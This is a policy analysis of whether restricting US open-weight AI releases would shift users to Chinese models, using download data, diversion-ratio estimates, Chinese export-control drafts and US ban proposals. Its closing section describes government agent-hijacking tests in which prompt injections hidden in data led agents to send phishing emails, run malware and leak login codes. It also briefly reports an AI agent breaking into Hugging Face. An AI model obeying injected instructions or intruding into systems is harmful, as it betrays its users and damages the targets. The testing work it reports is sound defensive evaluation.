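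Chinese companies were also publishing more. The Qwen3 family alone had 66 models, and Alibaba followed it with Qwen3.5 in February. Qwen had 153.6 million downloads that month, more than double the combined total of eight other leading developers. The launch favored Qwen in that comparison, but Qwen had also led the same group in December, when it had no major release, by 87.5 million downloads to 61.3 million.

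Smaller American developers were growing from a low base. Between August 2025 and late March 2026, Nvidia had 30.7 million downloads, the Allen Institute for AI 14.8 million and IBM 8.6 million. Even combined with those of gpt-oss, these downloads were far too few to stop China's share of all downloads from rising.

It is also unclear whether American developers won users back or found new ones, because nobody has published data that follow gpt-oss users over time. Those users may have come from Qwen, Llama or OpenAI's closed models, or may not have used open weights before. If many came from closed models, a US restriction might send them back to those models. The downloads do show that restricting American releases in mid-2025 would have taken away models that many people went on to use.

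### Gemma 4 and later American releases

Google released Gemma 4 in early April 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than the terms for earlier versions. Lambert and Brand give no adoption score for it. It was also missing from their 23 May lists of the most downloaded models, but those lists count lifetime downloads, and Gemma 4 was only about seven weeks old. Qwen3.5 35B, one of the most successful launches they recorded, was missing too.

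Google's 418 million downloads in 2026 up to mid-August include all of its models, some of them years old, so they don't show how many developers chose Gemma 4.

The evidence from hosting services is less encouraging for American developers. In July, Chinese models took all five top places on OpenRouter for the first time, with Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 in first, according to the Fortune commentary *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (Minevich, 2026). Neither Gemma 4 nor Nemotron 3 Super had reached the top five, several months after release. However, the investor Tunguz noted a strong recent showing on OpenRouter by Arcee, a small US laboratory.

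Meta returned later still with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a laptop. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for work with private data. Its size makes it a direct alternative to the mid-sized Qwen models that many developers adapt. Little public data could show its effect yet, since the mid-August totals include less than a week of its downloads.

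Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes the model for programming and long tasks, and at least seven hosting services offered it on the first day. Meta also says it can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, with a terabyte of memory between them. At two bytes per parameter, the model would need about 1.6 terabytes, so anyone running it on those computers would have to compress it.

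Five weeks after Meta released Muse Spark Open, two DeepSeek models still held the top places on OpenRouter. That is a short time to judge a model, but long enough for a popular one to appear in the rankings, as GLM-5.2 did within days in June. Licensing may partly explain the difference. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets companies use and sell it almost without conditions, whereas Meta says only that its terms let "many developers" use Muse Spark Open for free.

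## Estimating how many displaced users would choose Chinese models

Economists often predict where customers would go if a product disappeared, usually because two companies want to merge. If two supermarket chains propose a merger, for example, a competition authority may ask what share of one chain's customers would go to the other if their own shop closed. This share is the diversion ratio, which *From Unstructured Data to Demand Counterfactuals* (2026) defines as the fraction of consumers who switch from one group of products to another when the first is no longer available. For a US restriction, the first group is new American open-weight models and the second is Chinese ones.

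### From market shares to a diversion ratio

The simplest method needs only market shares. It assumes that displaced users spread over the remaining options in proportion to the shares those options already have:

diversion to Chinese open models = *s*(CN) ÷ (1 − *s*(US)),

where *s*(CN) is the Chinese open models' share of all use and *s*(US) is the American open models' share. If American open models had 20% of users and Chinese ones had 40%, the Chinese models would have half of the remaining 80%, so they would pick up half of the displaced users.

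Economists call this the logit formula, after a model of choice in which each user picks the option they value most. Part of an option's value is the same for everyone and part is random. The formula assumes the random parts are independent, so knowing that someone chose Llama doesn't help predict whether they would prefer Qwen or Claude as a replacement. In practice it probably helps a good deal. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed votes on the ranking site Arena and found that people's tastes differ significantly, mainly over features such as tone, length and formatting. Someone who loses a model is therefore likely to look for a similar one.

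The nested version of the formula allows for this by sorting models into groups and letting users prefer a replacement from the same group. If displaced users would accept only another open-weight model, closed models drop out of the calculation:

diversion to Chinese open models = *s*(CN) ÷ (*s*(open) − *s*(US)),

where *s*(open) is the share of all open-weight models together. Within the group, users still spread out in proportion to existing shares. *Demand Models for Market-Level Data with Closed-Form Inverses* (2026) notes that both versions are convenient to estimate but restrict the patterns of substitution they can represent.

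### A worked example from scientific papers

Dunivin's study of language models in scientific papers has the best data for trying out the two formulas, because it covers both closed and open models and includes people who run models on their own machines. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used a single model family, 44.0% used an open-weight model. Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss together accounted for 11.2% of the papers, and Chinese models for about 26.6% (60.5% of the open-weight share).

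If researchers who lost the American open models chose among everything left, the diversion ratio would be 26.6 ÷ 88.8, or about 30%. If they chose only among open models, it would be 26.6 ÷ 32.8, or about 81%. Multiplying each ratio by 11.2% gives the share of all these papers that would move to a Chinese model, which is 3.4% in the first case and 9.1% in the second.

The choice of method matters because the two ratios fall on either side of one half, which was the threshold for net harm in the earlier example. In that example, Chinese models were twice as harmful per user as American ones.

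Both ratios also depend on who is in the sample. Many of the papers come from Chinese institutions, whose researchers strongly prefer Chinese models. Among authors with no observed link to China, Dunivin's adjusted estimates are 9.2% for Chinese open models and 18.5% for other open models. Even if all those other models were American, the first method would give a ratio of only about 11% (9.2 ÷ 81.5).

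Applying the open-only method to authors with no link to China requires a guess, because Dunivin doesn't divide their use of non-Chinese open models by country. In the whole sample, Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss made up about 64% of non-Chinese open-model use. If the same share holds for these authors, American open models accounted for about 11.9% of their papers, and the method gives a diversion ratio of about 58%.

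The whole-sample figures have a similar gap. Dunivin puts 7.0% of the papers in a category of other open-weight models, most of them not Chinese. Some must be American, since the category would include families such as Microsoft's Phi. If all the non-Chinese models were American, the two whole-sample ratios would rise to about 32% and 97%. The open-only ratio is more sensitive because it includes few alternatives, so counting one more family as American removes a large share of them.

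Country data are also missing for most of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, which makes the 9.2% uncertain. And scientists aren't typical users. They publish their methods, often have access to university computers, and rarely have to run a model for millions of customers.

### Whether users of open models would accept closed ones

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, estimates how strongly users prefer to stay within a group. It uses weekly traffic and prices from August 2025 to February 2026. The prices of individual models hardly changed in those months, so Lisk combined the models into 20 products, such as one developer's flagship models or its cheap ones, whose average prices changed more.

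Prices can rise because demand is high, so simply comparing price and use would be misleading. Lisk therefore used the number and quality of competing models to predict each product's price, then estimated demand from the predicted prices. This works only if competitors affect a product's use solely through its price and its position within its group.

Lisk found that substitution was about 15 times stronger within the open and closed groups than between them. When one product's price rose by 10%, use of an average product rose by about 1.3% in the same group and by less than 0.1% in the other.

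In Lisk's model, a number called σ measures how strongly users tend to stay within their group. If σ is 0, groups make no difference and the proportional formula applies, and if it is 1, nobody leaves their group. Lisk estimated σ at 0.78, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.87.

That number makes it possible to calculate a diversion ratio between the two extremes. Let *S* be the share of all open models before the restriction, *w* the American part of that share, and *k* = 1 − σ. Without the American models, the open share becomes

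*S*′ = *S*(1 − *w*)ᵏ ÷ [*S*(1 − *w*)ᵏ + 1 − *S*].

In Dunivin's whole sample, the open share of papers (*S*) is 44.0%, and the fraction of those papers that would have to move (*w*) is 11.2 ÷ 44.0, or about 25%. With σ at 0.78, the open share falls only to 42.4%. Chinese models would have 81% of that, or 34.4% of all papers, which is 7.8 points more than before. Dividing this gain by the 11.2% of papers that had to move gives a diversion ratio of about 70%. With Lisk's confidence interval, the ratio ranges from 65% to 74%.

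| Assumption about displaced researchers | All papers | Authors with no observed link to China |
|---|---|---|
| They spread over all remaining models | 30% (3.4 points) | 10% (1.2 points) |
| They prefer open models as strongly as Lisk estimates | 70% (7.8 points) | 46% (5.5 points) |
| They accept only open models | 81% (9.1 points) | 58% (6.9 points) |

The right-hand column is based on a guess that 64% of the other open models were American, so its first ratio is slightly below the 11% maximum.

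The middle row applies a number from software developers on OpenRouter to scientists. It also uses the developers' response to price changes to predict what people would do if a model were never published. Lisk had to assume the size of the market outside OpenRouter, although changing that assumption barely affected the contrast between groups. Lisk also put all open models in one group, which is a more serious limitation for this question. The estimate suggests that users of open models would look for another open model, but it doesn't show whether users of American ones would be as happy with Qwen as with Mistral.

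Other studies of the same service also find a divide between open and closed models. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models handled about 80% of tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost six times as much as open models on average. Open models were used 63% to 88% less than closed models with similar prices and test scores. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and programming and cost about a tenth as much, but GPT-4.1 had far more traffic.

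Nagle and Yue suggest several possible reasons why customers passed over cheap, strong open models, including the cost of switching, trust in familiar brands and aversion to foreign models, but they could not determine how much each mattered. If aversion to foreign models was the main reason, many customers turned down a Chinese model that would have saved them money, and the formulas overestimate how many displaced users would accept one. But customers also passed over OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, which is American, so aversion to foreign models can't be the whole explanation.

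Another problem with using this evidence to predict what displaced users would do is that it mostly describes people who chose closed models and stayed with them. Displaced users would be people who wanted an open model even though most of the market preferred closed ones, so they probably had a reason for their choice.

Some displaced users would choose Chinese models because of price. Nagle and Yue calculated what would happen if open models did not exist and their users had to move to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. The extra cost was 1.0% to 3.5% of all spending on OpenRouter. That is small for the market as a whole, partly because developers such as Google sell cheap closed models. But open models accounted for only about 4% of spending, so their users would be paying roughly a quarter to four fifths more. Many of them would look first for another cheap open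 model, and in 2026 the most popular ones were Chinese.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that a model priced 10% lower was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more, and that people tended to use closed models for valuable work and open ones for large volumes of less valuable work. But they compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better, which hides some of the effect of price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model. When one host's price rose by 10%, its traffic fell by about 11%, though some of that drop occurred because OpenRouter's software automatically sends requests to cheaper hosts. Users of open models seem to respond to price when the product is otherwise the same.

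Open models' share of traffic can change without users switching to or from closed models. Demirer and colleagues report that their share of OpenRouter traffic rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. They attribute the fall to closed models from xAI, especially Grok Code Fast 1, which was free in at least one popular programming tool. But use of the other leading models continued on much the same path when Grok arrived, so most of its traffic seems to have been new. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) found that use of both open and closed models rose after R1 came out. These releases are weak evidence about what displaced users would do, because nobody had lost access to a model.

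The divide may also have weakened since these studies. In Lisk's data, open models had about a quarter of the traffic. By the autumn of 2026, Chinese models alone, most of them open, had around half. Some of that was new demand, but Lindy's move from Anthropic to DeepSeek shows that customers sometimes switch from closed to open models. A customer who has switched once for a better price could also switch back.

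### Needs that only open weights meet

All of the OpenRouter studies leave out people who run models on their own hardware. Nagle and Yue also exclude fine-tuned models. A closed service is the poorest substitute for people who run their own models or use fine-tuned ones, so the studies probably underestimate how many displaced users would insist on open weights.

Users who need open weights include organisations that must keep their data in-house and companies whose machines have no reliable internet connection. Some closed services let customers fine-tune a model, but the provider keeps the weights, so customers lose access if the provider withdraws the model. Dunivin notes that scientists have a similar need, because they can archive downloaded weights and run them again years later to check a result, whereas a provider can change a closed model at any time.

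Malicious users matter most for safety. Closed providers can block them, and they have little reason to care which country downloaded weights came from. The share of them who would switch to Chinese models could therefore be close to 100%, even if it were much lower for ordinary users.

Nobody has counted how many users have such needs. Most scientists with no link to China evidently manage without open weights, so a restriction would not displace them. It seems more accurate to assume that displaced users would want another open model than that they would spread across the whole market.

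The 46% to 70% range in the middle row of the table is therefore a reasonable starting point, and the lower end is more relevant for people outside China. Reluctance to use Chinese models would reduce the share further, as it seems to have done in Europe, where some governments began training their own models when Mistral's fell behind. The share would be higher if many users need to run models locally.

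### How older American weights change the estimate

Both formulas assume the American models disappear, but displaced users could keep using models published before the restriction. If a fraction *r* of displaced users did so, the diversion ratio would be (1 − *r*) × *d*, where *d* is the ratio among those who switch. If *d* were 46% and half of the displaced users stayed, 23% would go to Chinese models.

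This correction is especially large for the worked example. Llama accounts for 8.6 of the 11.2 percentage points, and papers published in early 2026 must have used Llama models released in or before April 2025. A restriction that began in 2026 would have left those models available. The researchers would be displaced only when they would otherwise have switched to a new American model.

How soon users switch models depends on the work they are doing. On hosting services, they can switch quickly. Demirer and colleagues found that the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of the traffic, and none had existed in February. Models that had led the market earlier in the year, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had almost disappeared.

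Old models last longer elsewhere. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studied requests to hosted open-weight models and found older and newer versions in use side by side, probably in part because customers had built products around the older ones. According to Lambert and Brand, Gemma kept about 10% of new derivatives on Hugging Face in a year with few releases, much as Llama did. In papers that compared several model families, Llama's share fell from 58.7% in 2024 to 41.3% in early 2026, a loss of less than a third.

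Many tasks don't need the best model. Demirer and colleagues used an index of test scores to rate the model that produced each token. In December 2025, the best available model scored above 0.7, but the median token came from a model that scored 0.44. Programming had the highest average, at 0.51, and translation the lowest, at 0.32. A translation company could therefore keep an old Llama model for years without losing much, while a company that sells programming tools might need a replacement within months.

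So *r* would probably be high in the first months of a restriction and then decline, starting with programmers and others who need the strongest models. The share going to Chinese models would rise as the American weights became outdated, unless Mistral or another non-Chinese developer caught up. An estimate made in the first year would miss much of the eventual shift to Chinese models.

### Small models and a frontier threshold

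A restriction might also cover only the most capable models. A threshold aimed at frontier models would probably exempt nearly all models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters alone account for about a third. Meta could still publish a successor to Llama 3.1 8B, so that model's users would have no need to switch.

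If the American models in Dunivin's papers had the same mix of sizes, a frontier threshold would affect about a quarter of their use, or 2.8% of the papers instead of 11.2%. Small American models would also remain available as alternatives. Under the two simple formulas, Chinese models would gain 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.4 to 9.1 under a complete ban.

These figures are rough because download counts exaggerate the importance of small models. A fixed threshold would also cover more models over time, since developers keep making models of the same size more capable.

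A frontier threshold would also affect different people. Someone who wants a small model often wants to run it on a laptop or a single server, and closed services can't meet that need. Very few people can run a model the size of Muse Spark Open, so most of its users reach it through a hosting company. They already send their data to someone else's computers, and many could use GPT or Claude instead if they were willing to pay more. Those who still wanted open weights of that size would find mostly Chinese ones, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Compared with a complete ban, a threshold would therefore displace fewer people and leave more of them able to use a closed model, but the diversion ratio would be higher among those who insisted on open weights.

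## Whether Chinese models would stay available and legal to use

These estimates assume that Chinese developers will keep releasing the weights of their best models and that people outside China can legally run them. In 2026, Chinese officials considered limiting the supply of these models, and US officials considered stopping Americans from using them.

### Kimi K3 and the July talks in Beijing

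Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The model scored near the top on standard tests and cost much less to use than comparable American ones. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua (2026), about four times as many as DeepSeek V3. Like Muse Spark Open, it is too big for most people to run without a hosting company.

Moonshot had a practical reason to give the weights away. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that three days after unveiling K3, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve K3 on their own machines. Chinese developers are generally short of hardware. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* puts AI spending by America's four biggest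 technology companies in 2025 at $350 billion or more, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese equivalents. As long as that gap lasts, Chinese companies benefit from letting foreigners run their models.

Beijing's position was less settled. On 21 July the Financial Times reported that the commerce ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter export controls (Trivium China, *China is still mulling model controls*, 2026). According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the talks had begun in June and covered both open and closed models. The options ran from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Yang's *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* (2026) said new limits could appear in the next revision of the country's export catalogue, and they later did.

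The heads of Chinese laboratories seemed unworried at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that month and reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The report expresses doubt that their confidence will last.

Xi Jinping opened the same conference on 17 July with a speech that called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Some observers took this as a commitment to open weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi then turned to risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders often pair development with security, and Webster concludes that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

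Webster thinks dissidents' use of open models is unlikely to push Beijing towards control, since identity checks and surveillance already make it hard to reach many people online in China. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible trigger. Officials evidently found that risk acceptable when DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out, but a model with much stronger hacking ability might change their minds.

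### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only under restrictions. It would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list. Of these 40, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce called the revision routine and said that most AI technology would remain free to export.

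*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises further details of the draft from a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. The draft sets three tests for large models: training that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or capability in the global top ten. Meeting any one seems to be enough. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size.

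For a displaced user abroad, the treatment depends on how the model arrives:

| How a Chinese model reaches users abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| New open weights that meet none of the tests | Apparently outside the controls |
| New open weights that meet a test | Controlled, but with an automatic licence |
| A copy deployed on the developer's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but an automatic licence is possible |
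| A copy installed on a foreign customer's machines | Controlled, probably with an ordinary licence |
| Access through a website, app or other online service | Outside the controls |
| Any model trained on "core data" | Banned |

The ministry says automatic licensing would let a developer export almost as soon as it files the paperwork. It presents this as support for an open-source ecosystem.

### What the draft would mean for a new flagship release

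Kimi K3 exceeds the 2-trillion-parameter threshold, but the controls would not apply to it because its weights were public months before the draft appeared. The controls would cover a successor of the same size, so Moonshot would have to declare that model to the commerce ministry before publishing it. Under the draft's terms, Moonshot would then receive a licence automatically.

Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register any listed technology they send abroad, including exports already under way on 16 October, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open-sourcing and overseas licensing, according to the CCTV-affiliated account. MiniMax confirmed its registration in a Hong Kong stock exchange filing on 23 October. The filing covered both recent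 models and models it expected to release, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). A delay of a few days would hardly affect a user's choice between Qwen and Llama.

The draft matters less for its immediate effects than for the restrictions it would let Beijing impose later. The ministry would learn of each flagship model before its release, and it could withdraw the automatic licence by revising the rules. The ministry already says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that Beijing can stop the outflow of models, even though it isn't doing so now.

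Some of the prohibitions could also apply to a flagship model. One covers technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and the separate restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. A strong general-purpose model can do both to some extent. If officials applied the ban only to purpose-built hacking tools, a model like K3 could still be released. If they applied it to any model above a certain hacking ability, Chinese developers could not publish the models that most worry American officials. The quick registrations in October suggest the narrow reading, but they are weak evidence of how officials would treat more capable models.

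The data rules might also bring a small model under the controls if it was trained on Chinese government or industrial records, because it could then contain "important data". But the draft would probably change nothing for most small Qwen models, which account for much of Qwen's popularity.

Comments closed on 15 November. As of early December, there is no public sign that the ministries have issued a final catalogue, so the interim registration rule presumably still applies.

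If Beijing did stop developers from releasing the weights of their flagship models, foreigners could keep the Chinese weights they had and use new models through the developers' own websites and apps. They could no longer run new flagship models on their own servers or those of an American host, as many American companies now prefer to do with Chinese models. A bank that won't send its data to a Chinese company would have no lawful way to use the newest Chinese models.

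### The US debate on banning Chinese models

In Washington, the arrival of Kimi K3 revived proposals that officials had dropped a year earlier. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four from 2025:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence.
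- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory about Chinese laboratories, which would have discouraged companies from using their models.
- The White House considered an order that companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.

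Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and supporters of a ban had a stronger case. Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the output of Anthropic's models and of using export-controlled Nvidia chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions.

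Moonshot denied the charge of distillation. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* reports that Lambert also doubted it, because Fable 5, the model Moonshot was accused of distilling, had been available for less than three weeks when K3 appeared. That makes heavy use of Fable 5 unlikely, although it doesn't rule out copying from earlier Claude models.

The new proposals included declaring a national emergency, which would let the president restrict commercial dealings with Chinese models, and banning the models from government systems. Officials also discussed disclosure requirements and warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. One of Axios' sources thought that procurement rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure would have the same effect as a ban, but more slowly. According to CEPA, Dean Ball of OpenAI similarly favoured official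 guidance that would make Chinese open models a regulatory risk for the companies using them.

On 22 July, nearly 200 startups in the new Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump, Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to oppose a broad ban. The signatories included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they asked for targeted safeguards instead and warned that a ban would kill hundreds of companies. A separate industry letter on American open weights followed two days later, though Just Security seems to treat the two letters as one.

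The startups also predicted that a ban would give the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. American open-weight models would have remained legal, so the startups apparently did not expect to replace Kimi or Qwen with gpt-oss or Gemma. They had an interest in making a ban sound damaging, but their prediction agrees with the House committees' finding that no American open model matched the Chinese ones.

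Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed a blanket ban on open weights at the end of July. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the world needs both open and closed frontier models. Anthropic wanted safety testing for capable models, stricter controls on chip exports and action against industrial-scale distillation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Just Security argues that its policy on distillation would in practice exclude Chinese models while sparing those from Mistral, Google or Nvidia.

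*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had neither imposed a general ban nor put the Chinese open-model companies on the Entity List over distillation. There is no public sign that this had changed by early December. American companies may still download Chinese weights and build products on them.

Anthropic had meanwhile added its own defences, which it said in October had cut the amount of reasoning text outsiders could extract from Claude by 90% to 99%. David Sacks suggested that such measures reduce the need for the government to step in. They might also slow the improvement of Chinese developers' next models, if those developers have relied heavily on distillation.

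### Procurement and device bans

Narrower bans have existed since early 2025, mostly on DeepSeek, and they bind governments and their suppliers:

| Government | What it prohibited | Whom the measure binds |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Use of DeepSeek's AI service (January 2025) | Government agencies |
| Australia | DeepSeek products on official systems and devices (February 2025) | Federal agencies |
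| Texas, New York and Virginia | DeepSeek's app on state devices (January and February 2025) | State agencies and employees |
| Czech Republic | DeepSeek products (July 2025) | The state administration |
| United States | DeepSeek's AI on military systems (defence act for fiscal 2026) | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it |

Many of these measures were adopted because DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. Running the weights on a disconnected server doesn't, but agencies have generally not distinguished between the two for their own staff. None of the measures in the table prohibits a private company or individual from downloading a Chinese model for other work.

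The Pentagon also keeps a list of companies it believes support China's military. It added Alibaba and Baidu on 8 June 2026, according to CISTEC's *中国における米国企業に対する両用品目の輸出禁止、政府調達禁止* (2026). The listing affects the Pentagon's own purchasing, but Airbnb can still use Alibaba's Qwen.

Two bills would go further. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from using or buying AI models from "foreign entities of concern", with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. It would also bar agencies from buying software that relies on those models, so a company that built its product on Qwen could lose its federal customers.

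Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would apply only to the Defense Department, but it names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. It would also cover derivatives made by fine-tuning, merging or distillation, so Cursor's Composer 2 would probably count as a Chinese model. Neither bill was law in mid-October. CTB with Zhou Zhou expect that such measures could discourage contractors and regulated industries from using Chinese models even where the law allows it.

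### How the policies would combine

A US restriction on American releases could coincide with an American ban on Chinese models, with Chinese export limits, or with both. The main sources of new open weights would then be as follows:

| Policies in force | For law-abiding users in the US | For users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| US restriction only | Chinese and European developers | Chinese and European developers |
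| US restriction and US ban on Chinese models | European developers | Chinese and European developers |
| US restriction and Chinese export limits | European developers | European developers |
| US ban on Chinese models only | American and European developers | Everyone |

In every case, people could also keep using older weights or switch to a closed model, and developers in other countries, such as South Korea, might fill part of the gap.

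Opponents of a restriction usually have in mind one that covers only US models. In that case, Chinese weights remain a legal alternative, and often the best one, and the diversion ratios from the last section apply with little adjustment.

Adding a US ban on Chinese models would reduce diversion only among Americans who obey it. If *d* is the diversion ratio without the ban, *u* the share of displaced users who are in the United States and *p* the share of those Americans who would obey the ban, the new ratio is *d* × (1 − *u* × *p*). For example, if *d* is 46%, *u* is 30% and *p* is 90%, diversion falls to about 34%. The true value of *u* is unknown, and the formula holds only if Americans would otherwise switch at the same rate as everyone else.

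If the US banned Chinese models, compliance would vary by user. Airbnb would stop using Qwen, but a criminal who wants to write malware would not. Law-abiding Americans would switch to closed models such as Claude, to Mistral's models or to the American weights they already had. Developers in Jakarta or Nairobi could keep choosing Qwen, so most of the predicted loss of American influence abroad would still happen.

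Chinese export limits would have a wider effect because they would restrict supply everywhere. If both governments withheld flagship weights, users seeking new ones would need a supplier in a third country, and Europe's share of new derivatives was only 4% in February 2026. Many would probably keep old weights or accept a closed service. US restrictions would then send users to Chinese models only below Beijing's thresholds. Those include most small models, which a frontier-only US restriction would also exempt.

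A US restriction might give Beijing a reason to keep allowing open-weight releases, because Chinese developers would gain more users from each release if they had fewer American competitors. But those developers could also start charging for their best models, because customers would have fewer free alternatives. There is little evidence yet on which effect would matter more.

### Arguments over a paired policy

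Few people in Washington have proposed both restricting American releases and banning Chinese models. According to Just Security, the administration favours open models as long as American companies supply them. CEPA reports that Lutnick was considering ways to encourage American laboratories to publish more. Encouraging releases is nearly the opposite of restricting them, and if Chinese models were banned under those conditions, users would move to American open-weight models as well as closed ones.

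The main argument for pairing a restriction on US releases with a ban on Chinese models is consistency. If a model's abilities are dangerous enough to justify keeping American weights private, the same abilities are no safer in Chinese weights. A restriction on its own would also penalise Meta and Google while leaving Alibaba free to serve their former users in the United States. A ban would close that market to Alibaba, and a rule on derivatives would stop companies from evading the ban by renaming a modified Qwen. The ban could also work fairly well against large firms, which have lawyers and public products, and against the hosting companies that most people need to run a model as big as K3.

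The main argument against banning Chinese models is that a ban would least affect the people most likely to misuse them. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) argues that a US ban would do nothing about cyberthreats, since everyone outside the country could still get the weights, and would put American researchers at a disadvantage. It also argues that a ban could damage safety talks with Beijing. That damage could now be greater, because the talks led the two governments to set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI in September, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

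Security teams could also lose a useful tool. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with a closed American model, but the model's safeguards blocked the request as hacking. Hugging Face then completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on its own machines. An older American open model or a European one might have done the same. But under a paired policy, American security teams could not lawfully use a Chinese model even when it was the best open model for the job.

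DoorDash estimates that replacing an embedded model would take up to six months, which suggests that a long transition period would reduce the disruption for larger companies. Startups object on cost, and a transition period would not help a startup whose product is affordable only because the model is cheap.

Instead of a ban, Just Security proposes requiring every sufficiently capable model, whatever its origin, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before companies could offer it on the American market. A Chinese developer's refusal to cooperate would matter less with open weights, because testers can download the model. The US standards agency NIST has already made a preliminary assessment of K3. The rule would leave safer models available, so it would displace fewer users than a ban would. But like a ban, it would affect only people who follow American law, and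 everyone else could still download a Chinese model that failed the tests.

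## The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek's safeguards

The argument that a US restriction would make the world less safe depends on Chinese models having weaker safeguards than the American ones they would replace. The main official evidence comes from an evaluation published on 30 September 2025 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within NIST. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. Three of the American models were closed (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and Anthropic's Opus 4), and the fourth was OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss.

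Most of the benchmarks measured abilities such as programming, hacking and mathematics. CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent built on each model, how often a jailbreak worked, and how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives.

### Agent hijacking

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, such as answering someone's email. The agent receives its user's instructions and the data it reads as a single input, so an attacker who puts text in an email or web page may be able to give it instructions too. In a hijacking test, evaluators give the agent an ordinary task in a simulated workplace and hide a malicious instruction in the data it needs. The attack success rate is the share of these scenarios in which the agent carries out the malicious instruction.

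CAISI ran its test with AgentDojo, a public framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025). Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

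The gap varied by task. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that R1 tried to send two-factor login codes to an attacker in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. In one set of tests, V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the leading American model produced none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

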